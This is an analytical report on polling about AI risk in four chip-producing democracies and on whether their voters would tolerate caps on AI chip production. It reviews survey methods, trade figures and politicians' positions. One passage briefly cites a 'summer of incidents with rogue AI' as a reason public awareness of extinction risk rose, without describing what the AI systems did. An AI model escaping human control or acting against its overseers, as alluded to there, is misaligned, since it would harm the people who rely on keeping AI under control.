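# Public opinion on AI risk in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and whether it leaves room for limits on AI chips

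## What the four countries make, what a limit would cost them and what polls can measure

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and four democracies make most of what goes into them. Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea the memory. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits, and Japan supplies other equipment and many of the materials. Some people who fear that humans could lose control of AI have proposed capping how many of these chips the world makes. A cap would fall mostly on factories in these four places. Their governments have to win elections, so it matters how much AI worries voters and what they would give up to slow it down.

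### What each country supplies

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best known, but Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which etches them onto silicon wafers and joins each finished processor to its memory in a single package. AMD and Google, which design competing accelerators, also rely on TSMC. TSMC has opened plants in the United States and Japan, but its most advanced production is still concentrated in Taiwan.

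An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the data. High-bandwidth memory eases this bottleneck by stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically through the stack and sitting right beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. The third producer, Micron, is American but has large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan.

Both kinds of factory need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines that use it. Each costs well over €100 million.

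Japan's part is split among many firms. Tokyo Electron's products include equipment that coats a wafer with light-sensitive film and develops the film after a lithography machine has exposed it. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the film. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest producers of bare wafers.

These industries are much more important to some of the four economies than to others. The table gives rounded figures for 2024, a year for which all four can be compared.

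| Country | Measure | Amount in 2024 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Exports of integrated circuits (Ministry of Finance) | about US$165 billion | about 35% of goods exports |
| South Korea | Exports of semiconductors (trade ministry) | about US$142 billion | about 21% of goods exports |
| Japan | Exports of chip-making equipment (Ministry of Finance) | about ¥4.5 trillion | about 4% of goods exports |
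| Netherlands | ASML's worldwide sales (company accounts) | about €28 billion | equal to about 2.5% of GDP |

The percentage in the Dutch row overstates what ASML adds to national income, because the company's sales include the value of parts it buys abroad. Japan's row leaves out wafers, chemicals and finished chips, and Taiwan's leaves out the AI servers that Taiwanese firms assemble, which customs officials count under another heading.

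All four rows also include much that is unrelated to AI, since phones, cars and washing machines contain chips too. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue. But AI has driven much of the industry's growth since then. South Korea's semiconductor exports rose to about US$173 billion in 2025, roughly 24% of its total exports, and demand from AI data centres was a main reason. The 2024 figures therefore probably understate what these countries now have at stake.

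### What an AI chip limit would be

An AI chip limit is a proposed ceiling, set by agreement, on how many AI accelerators, or how much of the equipment and memory for them, firms may produce. Existing export controls restrict who may buy instead. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. Neither measure limits how much a firm may produce for other customers.

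Which countries lose sales first depends on which product is limited. A limit on accelerators would reduce TSMC's sales at once and the Korean memory makers' sales almost as quickly, since accelerators need high-bandwidth memory. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales later, as their customers put off new factories. A limit on lithography machines would reduce Dutch and Japanese sales first, while factories already running in Taiwan and South Korea would carry on with the machines they have.

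The effect of a limit depends as much on its level as on where it applies. If governments froze accelerator output at its present volume, no production line would close, but the industry would lose future growth. Scarcity would also raise the price of each chip, so TSMC and SK Hynix might recover part of the loss through higher margins, much as oil exporters can when they hold back supply. Equipment makers could not, because chipmakers that aren't expanding buy few new machines. A ceiling well below present output would idle plants and eliminate jobs. Voters may well judge a freeze and a deep cut differently, and a poll question that mentions only "limits" does not separate them.

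The four governments would have to consent because the factories are on their territory and subject to their laws. The United States has some power to apply pressure from outside. ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington claims a say over where they go on that basis, which lets it block sales. Setting a production quota for a plant in Hsinchu or Icheon would be much harder without the local government's help. One refusal could also undo the arrangement. If Taiwan accepted a ceiling on accelerators and South Korea did not, customers could try to move their orders to Samsung, which manufactures processors as well as memory. Each government would therefore want to know that the others had signed before it asked its own voters to bear the cost. China, which also makes accelerators, would need a separate agreement.

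### How to read a poll

A poll estimates what millions of people think from the answers of a thousand or so. That works best with a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. An ordinary commercial online panel consists instead of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The pollster can weight their answers to match the population by age or sex, but weighting cannot fully correct for other differences. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than other people, which could bias a poll about AI.

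How people are recruited into a sample matters much more than the device they answer on. *Methodology* (2025), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research institute, describes a March 2025 survey of 3,605 members of the Center's standing panel in the United States, all but 145 of whom answered online. It was still a probability sample, because Pew had recruited the panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, though, the cumulative response rate was only 3%.

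The margin of error describes the uncertainty that comes from questioning a sample in place of the whole population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points either way. With 500 it is 4.4. Weighting widens the margin somewhat. For Pew's 3,605 respondents the formula gives 1.6 points, but Pew reported 1.9, the margin for a simple random sample of roughly 2,700. If two countries each have 1,000 respondents, the gap between them has a margin of about 4.4 points, so sampling error alone may explain a three-point difference between the Dutch and the Japanese. The same applies to a change from one year to the next.

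This arithmetic doesn't cover errors that come from the question itself, which can easily be larger on a subject like AI. One source of error is how answers on a scale are grouped. The International Social Survey Programme, a group of research institutes that ask the same questions in many countries, asked people how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, on an 11-point scale. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) counts answers from 0 to 3 as "uncomfortable" and those from 4 to 6 as a middle group. If it also counted 4 as uncomfortable, the uncomfortable group would be larger even though people's answers were the same. On another question, about jobs, its "worried" group includes both the very worried and the somewhat worried.

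Middle options are a particular problem when comparing polls from Asia and the West. A 1995 study by the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that secondary-school students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of a scale more often than those in the United States and Canada. A large middle group in a Japanese poll may therefore partly reflect a habit of choosing the midpoint.

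Pew's main AI question has a middle option of this kind. It asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Ipsos, a French polling company, asks whether people agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. Both questions measure general concern about AI as a whole, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage from them. Someone who is equally nervous and excited would count as worried in the Ipsos survey and as balanced in Pew's.

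Gallup, the American polling firm, ran into this problem when it tested questions for its 2026 World Poll. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes Gallup's long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many would not choose. An Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a British participant was calm about their own prospects but uneasy about jobs for people starting their careers. Gallup dropped the forced choice and now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so a respondent can report being both happy and worried.

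The interviews also exposed a more basic problem, that most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition confused them, so Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup settled on a list of common uses and named products. The list helps people answer, but it also makes them think of today's consumer tools. Someone who says AI worries them may be thinking of homework essays, so their answer is little evidence of what they think about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes mass death, up to human extinction. To measure fear of catastrophe, unemployment or fraud, a pollster has to ask about each by name.

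Trust is ambiguous in the same way. Gallup asks whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told the technology site 404 Media that this is one specific dimension of trust (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). It is separate from trust to regulate, which is confidence that a named government or body will regulate AI effectively. A person who thinks chatbots are unreliable might still think the ministry that oversees them does its job very well.

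For a government considering an AI chip limit, the hardest thing to learn from a poll is salience, the importance people give an issue when they judge a government or vote. Respondents can support a rule without giving anything up, so salience can be low even where support is nearly unanimous. Pollsters measure it by asking people to choose among issues. GZERO Media (2026) described one such survey in June, in which the British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries to pick their top concerns for the next five years from a list that included AI development, immigration and energy security. The survey covered Japan but not South Korea, the Netherlands or Taiwan.

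Pollsters can also tell respondents what a policy will cost them. The resulting fall in support is the cost penalty. The cleanest way to measure it is to give the price to a randomly chosen half of the sample and leave it out for the rest. Because chance alone decides who sees the price, any sizeable gap in support between the halves is due to the price. A plain question about whether AI needs more rules cannot measure the cost penalty, however large the sample.

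### The main surveys and which countries they cover

Five cross-national surveys carry much of the evidence on these publics. Taiwan is missing from at least three of them.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Method | Japan, South Korea, Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 | 8 January to 26 April 2025, outside the U.S. | National samples; telephone in these three countries | All three | No |
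| Pew 2026 | 8 February to 13 May 2026, outside the U.S. | National samples; telephone, face-to-face or online, by country | All three | No |
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 2026 | Online panels | All three | No |
| Gallup World Poll 2026 | 2026, results appearing in stages | Random national samples | Netherlands in the first release; Japan and South Korea unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| International Social Survey Programme | Late 2022 to early 2026, by country | National surveys; methods vary | All three | Yes |

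Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025) and expanded its AI study to 37 in 2026, according to Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. The 2026 survey had more than 50,000 respondents between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, a companion report from the same spring by Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), lists 36 countries outside the United States, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan. Adding the United States gives 37, the same total as the AI study. Pew's two rounds are the best source for tracking change in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

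Ipsos is useful because it repeats its questions every year, but its figures need more caution. Its samples in South Korea and the Netherlands have usually been around 500 people, and in most countries it interviews nobody over 74, which in Japan leaves out about one person in six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium, sets Ipsos results beside those of Pew and several other surveys from 2024 to 2026. This is convenient, but percentages from different questions are not directly comparable.

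Gallup's World Poll could eventually fill some of the gaps. Gallup's *World Poll Methodology* describes randomly selected, nationally representative samples in more than 150 countries, and the poll has covered all four places in past years. Gallup plans to ask its AI questions, developed with Microsoft, in more than 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published in September, reports the first results, from 37 countries. People who have never heard of AI skip the questions about attitudes, so Gallup's percentages may describe only adults who have heard of it.

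The International Social Survey Programme is the only survey in the table that certainly includes Taiwan. It covers about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, and its three AI questions are about machines taking over jobs, riding in a driverless car and having an operation performed by a robot. According to Bautista and colleagues, fieldwork ran from late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, to early 2026, so people in two countries shown in the same chart may have answered years apart. The questions also don't cover regulation, catastrophic risk or the chip industry. Evidence for Taiwan on those subjects has to come mostly from polls taken within Taiwan, which use their own wording and can seldom be compared directly with polls in the other three countries.

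## Three views on whether voters would accept limits on AI chips

Few people have argued in public about how voters would react to a limit on AI chips. Most of the relevant arguments come from debates about export controls, where TSMC should build its factories, and whether to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). These arguments support three views. Voters might back a government that agreed to a limit, punish it, or pay so little attention that firms, ministries and allies decide.

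### Voters would back a limit

Campaigners against superintelligence come closest to asking for a limit on AI chips. In December 2025 PauseAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, held a protest in Amsterdam that drew about 25 people. It called on the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own customers. This would not cap the number of machines ASML makes, but if chipmakers refused the terms, they would get no new machines and the growth of accelerator output would slow.

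An April 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, goes much further and calls for an international agreement to close the factories that make the most advanced chips, with buyouts to compensate the companies. The author thinks consumers would hardly notice, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately and the main thing they would give up "is just AI". The post names the United States as the main obstacle and treats closing plants in Taiwan and the Netherlands as easy if governments want it. It does not discuss whether Taiwanese or Dutch voters would want the closures.

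The case that voters would accept limits on AI chips rests on polls about AI in general. The argument is that people are already uneasy about AI, most want somebody to control it, and fear of the worst outcomes is spreading. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majorities for an independent authority over generative AI in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024, including South Korea. The Amsterdam-based Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI. That share has risen almost fivefold since December 2022, according to the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI caused the latest jump. It expects higher awareness to make regulation significantly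 more likely, and adds that people who know of the risk, and some who don't, often support a pause ordered by the government.

Supporters of this view also want countries to act together, which is their answer to the objection that no country would hurt its own industry. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* accepts that the economic incentives are too strong for a single country to pause, so it proposes an international agreement. Another plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would have a coalition restrict exports of AI hardware once its members made up at least 20% of both the world's economy and its population. A Dutch or Korean minister could then tell voters that competitors had accepted the same terms. If the agreement only froze output, the minister could add that no factory would close.

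Campaign groups sometimes read more into their polls than the answers support. When the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* appeared, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from a poll in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, with the 95% being everyone who did not. Only about two-thirds wanted superhuman AI held back until it is proven safe, or for good, according to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. *2025 Poll Results*, from ControlAI, which campaigns for strict rules, reports British majorities of around seven in ten for slowing superintelligence and for licensing AI developers. In these polls, neither group told respondents in a chip-making country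 that the rule would fall on their own exports.

Some of the evidence from people worried about AI is also less favourable than the headlines suggest. The Existential Risk Observatory questions only about 300 people at a time, through a website that pays participants, and calls its method rough. Otto, who posts its results, wrote in December 2025 that majority support for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction was "still unlikely". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely American voters surveyed preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules.

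Sacchi and Buzzelli's other main finding is that their respondents wanted the strictest rules on workplace AI when it destroyed jobs without raising profits, and much looser rules when it created new jobs as well. The AI boom is creating jobs in Icheon, where SK Hynix makes memory chips. If people there reason the same way, they may be more tolerant of AI than other Koreans.

### Voters would punish it

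In Taiwan, the argument against giving up chip production is about war as well as money. Many Taiwanese call the industry a "silicon shield" because other countries depend so heavily on Taiwan's chips that they have a strong reason to prevent a Chinese attack. In March 2025, TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in American factories. Fu Kun-chi, chief whip of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), responded by asking where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company" (Michigan Public, 2025).

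The dispute grew in September, when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs. Focus Taiwan's *KMT lawmakers slam U.S. '50-50' chip idea after Lutnick comments* (2025) quotes the KMT lawmaker Hsu Yu-chen, who called the idea exploitation and plunder and accused the government of secretly handing over the shield. Huang Kuo-chang, leader of the smaller Taiwan People's Party, called the proposal an attempt to "hollow out the foundations of Taiwan's technology sector", according to AsiaNews' *Taiwan's microchips and the tariff battle with Trump*. The government also rejected it. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025) quotes Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun as saying "we will not agree to such a condition".

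Taiwanese politicians who disagree about almost everything else all thought it unwise to be seen giving chips away. That is decent evidence of what they believe about voters, since they risk losing office if they are wrong. They could also cite a poll, reported by the Taipei Times, from a foundation chaired by the KMT's Johnny Chiang. More than four in five respondents opposed letting TSMC transfer its most advanced process to the United States, though the foundation recruited them through Facebook advertisements. Chiang was more cautious, saying Taiwan should build up other industries so that it doesn't rely on TSMC alone.

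All of these people were objecting to production moving abroad, so their words apply only imperfectly to a limit on AI chips. Under a limit that cut every country's output by the same proportion, Taiwan would keep its share of the world's advanced chips, and foreign customers would have no new factory elsewhere to turn to. A careful government could therefore argue that the shield was intact, but its opponents could simply say that it had agreed to make fewer chips because foreigners asked.

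South Korean candidates compete for chip plants. Samsung and SK Hynix are building a cluster in Yongin, south of Seoul, at a planned cost of 1,000 trillion won (about $680 billion). The Korea Times' *Local elections reignite debate on $680 bil. chip cluster location* (2026) describes what candidates wanted before the local elections of June 2026. The conservative mayor of Gumi promised to win a plant for his city and wanted part of the cluster moved out of Yongin. The governor of Gangwon, from the same party, wanted a cluster in Wonju. Yongin's mayor, also a conservative, opposed moving any of the plants, and the ruling party's candidate for provincial governor promised to speed up construction in Yongin. None of them proposed building fewer plants, though they disagreed about where to put them.

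Voters in Yongin were less focused on the chip plants than the candidates were. The city has never re-elected a mayor, which makes it a good place to look for an issue that decides votes. Asia Business Daily's *[Report] Yongin Emphasizes Voting for Individuals... Strong Opposition to Semiconductor Relocation* describes banners against relocation throughout the district where the plants are to be built, and none in the other two. A wholesaler had heard someone in a beauty salon say that only a conservative vote would save the industry, but she did not believe anyone could move it. A 36-year-old office worker planned to vote on housing. The report is based on a few conversations and not a survey, but it suggests that attachment to chip plants may be strongest near them.

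In the Netherlands, the same attitude appears as a fear that ASML will leave. The company threatened in early 2024 to expand abroad, and the cabinet responded with a €2.5 billion package for the Eindhoven region. *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) justifies the spending by citing the industry's contribution to national earnings, jobs, security and autonomy. The following year, a minister, Vincent Karremans, said in a debate on the industry that European heads of state were phoning Dutch chip firms to lure them away (DutchNews.nl, 2025). A cabinet that has spent money to keep ASML growing at home would find it hard to explain an agreement to stop that growth.

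None of these politicians is Japanese. Japan is building its own chip clusters in Hokkaido and Kyushu, which the mayor of Gumi cited as an example to follow. These clusters are evidence of what the Japanese state wants, but only indirect evidence of what voters would punish.

Chips may also become more valuable to these countries as bargaining assets as AI advances. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj discusses a proposal by the writer Judith Dada that countries pool assets such as ASML, Korean memory and Japanese equipment to bargain for access to the best American AI. Forethought, a research group, describes a similar deal in which countries exchange chips for frontier models. Both ideas require the four countries to keep supplying chips, so a politician who favoured either one could attack a limit for giving up the country's best bargaining asset.

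### Voters would leave it to others

Despite the anger in Taipei, Taiwan's government reached a trade agreement with Washington in January 2026 that included a pledge to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Cheng called this an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry, not a relocation, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). The KMT demanded that the legislature review the agreements, as Focus Taiwan's *KMT calls for legislative review of Taiwan-U.S. trade agreements* (2026) reports, but by then the two governments had settled the terms. Public opinion may have made the Taiwanese negotiators tougher, but it did not prevent a deal.

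Dutch voters had even less to do with the export controls on ASML. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks that stopped ASML from selling China some of its deep ultraviolet machines, an older kind of lithography machine. President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two sides reached an unpublished deal that month. When the minister later informed parliament, DutchNews.nl (2023) called the details "sketchy". One former American official told Dylan that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Interviewees attributed Dutch bargaining power to skilled officials, Rutte's personal attention and close cooperation with ASML, which joined some of the calls. Voters play no part in Dylan's account. Japan followed the same American policy, and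 Clingendael, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, lists Canon and Nikon beside ASML among the firms that policy targeted.

This could happen again with an AI chip limit if voters care more about other things. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, none of them among the four places this report covers, and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They argue that when the public gives an issue such low priority, elites and institutions mainly determine the policy. They regret this, because they want to mobilise the public. In South Korea, AsiaNews' *Neck and neck in Seoul, Democrats bank on the 'Lee effect'* (2026) named housing, not AI or chips, as the hot issue of the June elections.

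Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks low salience is an advantage. In *Seductive Salience* he argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends more on the economy and unrelated grievances than on the merits of the policy. He writes that "a popular movement for a pause seems doomed to fail", and argues that progress on international safety agreements has to come from officials meeting out of public view. His examples are American, and he does not discuss production ceilings. He also expects AI to become a major political issue within a few years, so the advantage may not last.

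The window may already be closing. Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork in June 2025, more than a year before the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger of losing control of AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli think that resignation, in September 2026, may mark a turning point in the politics of regulation.

The export controls are also a weak precedent for a severe limit. ASML said in 2023 that it expected no significant financial effect. Its sales to China rose steeply that year before the new rules fully applied, and it did not have to lay off anyone in Veldhoven. A freeze might get as little notice, but idling half of a Korean memory plant would be widely reported.

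### The facts that would decide between them

The answer may differ from country to country. In each it depends on six questions of fact.

1. How strong is the worry about AI? Voters who are only mildly uneasy are unlikely to accept a large loss. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that good feelings about AI outnumbered bad ones in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's first release.

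2. What is the worry about? Fewer accelerators would slow work on the most powerful systems, but would do little for someone worried about fraud or about what chatbots say to children. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk the least.

3. Whom do people trust? A limit needs inspectors at home and foreign governments that keep their word. People can want AI regulated and still doubt that their own ministry, or Beijing, would do its part.

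4. How do people see the chip industry? They may think of it as the nation's wealth, as its protection or as a large employer in somebody else's province. In Taiwan it also matters whether they would regard an equal cut for every country as the same kind of loss as a factory moved to Arizona.

5. What does a price do to support? If 70% favour a limit and the cost penalty is ten points, a government still has a majority. If the penalty is thirty, it doesn't.

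6. Does the issue move votes? This has to be asked about AI and about chips separately. If few people vote on AI but many vote on chips, a government that accepts a limit risks a great deal and gains almost nothing. If few vote on either, it can do what its officials, its chip firms and Washington agree on.

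## How worried people in the four countries are about AI

In the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, people with mixed feelings about AI outnumber those who are mainly worried. People are more pessimistic about jobs, especially in South Korea, where three in four think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country. Much less is known about Taiwan, because the International Social Survey Programme did not ask about AI in general.

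### Concern, nervousness and excitement

Between January and April 2025, Pew asked people by telephone how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. In March and April 2026, Ipsos asked online panels whether products and services using AI made them nervous and, in a separate question, excited. The Pew figures below are from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), and the others are from Ipsos (2026).

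| Country | Pew 2025: more concerned | Pew 2025: more excited | Pew 2025: equally both | Ipsos 2026: nervous | Ipsos 2026: excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% | 16% | 48% | 47% | 34% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 55% | 31% | 47% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 61% | 40% | 74% |
| Taiwan | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed |

The Dutch are about as worried as people elsewhere. Their 34% in the Pew survey equals the median for the 25 countries Pew covered, and their 47% in the Ipsos survey is close to the 32-country average of 50% reported in Ipsos' *The British reserve*. They stand out for their lack of enthusiasm. Only about a third say AI products excite them, not far above the 29% in Britain, where 62% are nervous.

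Japanese respondents reported less nervousness and less excitement. The share who were nervous and the share who were excited add up to only 78%, so at least 22% reported neither feeling. Many may have seen little of AI so far. In the same survey, 45% of Japanese respondents said AI had significantly changed their daily lives (PR Times, *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives*, 2026), compared with an average of 54% across all the countries surveyed (Ipsos, 2026).

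South Koreans are far more excited than either. Ipsos (2026) groups them with the Chinese (83% excited) and Indonesians (76%) as highly enthusiastic. Highly enthusiastic countries can also be nervous. In India 79% are excited and 63% nervous, and Thailand is similar. The share of South Koreans who are nervous, 40%, is therefore fairly low for such an excited country, though it exceeds Japan's 31% by more than sampling error would explain.

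South Korea is the least worried country in Pew's survey, and Japan is in Ipsos's. But subtracting the share of people who are worried from the share who are excited gives the same order in both surveys. South Korea is highest (+6 points in Pew's, +34 in Ipsos's), Japan is second (−12 and +16) and the Netherlands is last (−18 and −13). Many South Koreans seem to have some worry and a lot of excitement, and Pew counts them as excited because its question has people weigh one feeling against the other.

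Many of the people who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited about AI probably have no strong feelings about it either way. In Japan 55% gave this middle answer, but only 31% told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, so at most 31% can have been both nervous and excited. The corresponding maximum is 40% in South Korea, where 61% gave Pew the middle answer, and 34% in the Netherlands, where 48% did. The surveys took place a year apart and reached people in different ways, and "concerned" is a milder word than "nervous", but the gaps are still wide. A campaign for or against an AI chip limit might still win over the people without strong feelings.

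Gallup's first results, from September 2026, are more positive. Chalfant reports that Gallup found more good feelings than bad in 34 of 37 countries, and that in 25 of them most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The Netherlands was one of the 37, but these totals don't show how the Dutch answered. The results are more positive partly because of the questions, since someone who would give Pew the middle answer can still report a good feeling to Gallup.

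### What has changed since 2023

Nervousness about AI jumped with the arrival of ChatGPT. Ipsos's international average rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed near half since, though the list of countries has changed a little. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) says that attitudes "haven't shifted much" since that jump, even though the technology has improved quickly. The average was 50% in 2026, so for the period after 2023 the Ipsos series gives little support to Stanford HAI's description of nervousness as growing.

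An average over 32 countries can hide changes in individual countries, and Pew's second round found "growing concern in some places", according to the subtitle of Lippert's September 2026 report. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, but these medians don't measure change because Pew added 12 countries in between.

Countries surveyed in both rounds are a better guide. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Pew results, lists the most concerned publics of 2026. Compared with 2025, concern rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia, from 48% to 52% in Brazil and from 50% to 52% in the United States. Most of these changes are small enough to be sampling error, and a list of the most concerned countries will tend to include more countries where concern rose than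 where it fell. Italy, which tied with the United States for first place in 2025, is not on the 2026 list.

The share of South Koreans who were mainly excited about AI hardly changed, at 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. In the Netherlands, the clearest change was in awareness. The share of Dutch adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 46% in 2025 to more than half in 2026.

Concern about AI may be rising among young people in Japan. In most countries, older people are still more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, but АПН reports that the recent growth in concern has come from the young, and that this is especially noticeable in Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia. A sample of 1,000 Japanese adults would include only about 200 people under 35. In a group that small, a change from one year to the next has to be roughly nine points before sampling error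 becomes an unlikely explanation, so a rise that stands out is probably not trivial. It would still barely change the national figure, because people under 35 are about a fifth of Japanese adults, and a ten-point rise among them adds only two points to the total.

Jobs may be the reason. The United States is the only country where Pew has asked its question about AI and jobs more than once, and answers there changed most among the young. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%. Young Japanese face a different job market, with employers short of graduates, so the American explanation may not apply to them.

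Young people are increasingly worried about AI, but many are also excited about it. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%), according to *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the report.

### Why South Koreans expect job losses but are not more worried

In 2025 South Koreans were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI than people in any of the other 24 countries Pew surveyed. In 2026, 76% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, a share matched only in Australia. 54% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any of the 37 countries surveyed that year.

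Australia makes this harder to understand. Australians gave almost the same two forecasts (76% expected fewer jobs and 52% a wider gap), but their mood was very different, with 53% mainly concerned about AI, more than anywhere else.

In 2026, as in the earlier survey, more South Koreans were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, according to АПН. But TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) names Israel as the only country where that was so. If the South Korean lead was less than about four points, it was within sampling error, which might be why only АПН counts it. Either way, South Korea was not among the most concerned countries, which included Australia.

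#### The wording of the questions

Much of the puzzle comes from Pew Research Center's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". People who chose it are still concerned, and 61% of South Koreans did, the largest share in the survey. The next table uses Pew's 2025 figures and adds the middle group first to the concerned and then to the excited.

| Country | Mainly concerned | At least as concerned as excited | At least as excited as concerned |
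|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 77% | 83% |
| Japan | 28% | 83% | 71% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| Australia | 49% | 87% | 51% |
| United States | 50% | 88% | 48% |

South Korea is unremarkable on the wider definition of concern. Its 77% is the same as Spain's and just above Sweden's 76%, and seven of the 25 countries are lower. South Korea stands out in the last column, where it ranks first of the 25 countries and Japan ranks second. South Koreans are about as likely as Swedes to have some concern about AI, but much more likely to be excited too.

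These results also don't require anyone to hold contradictory views. In 2026, 24% of South Koreans did not predict fewer jobs, and 21% were mainly excited, so in principle everyone who was mainly excited could also be someone who did not expect job losses. Most of those who did expect job losses could be in the middle, which is a reasonable position for someone who finds AI useful but thinks it will put people out of work.

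The question about jobs also asks for a forecast, and people can predict job losses without being worried about them. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, and its statistics office projects that the working-age population will fall by more than half between 2022 and 2072. A country with far fewer workers could manage with fewer jobs. But the answers about inequality suggest that most South Koreans do not expect the change to be painless.

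South Koreans were also unusually willing to make a forecast. In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% little difference and 9% more, while 25% were not sure, TechSpot reports. So in a typical country, roughly two-thirds of people with a definite opinion expected fewer jobs. In South Korea, 76% of all respondents expected fewer, which leaves at most 24% for all the other answers. South Korea is still pessimistic, but the gap between 76% and 46% exaggerates how much it differs from other countries.

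#### Familiarity with AI

Perhaps South Koreans are relaxed because they haven't thought much about AI. In 2025 only 21% had heard or read a lot about it, the lowest share among the rich countries Pew surveyed. Japan's share was 53%, the highest of all 25 countries in the survey.

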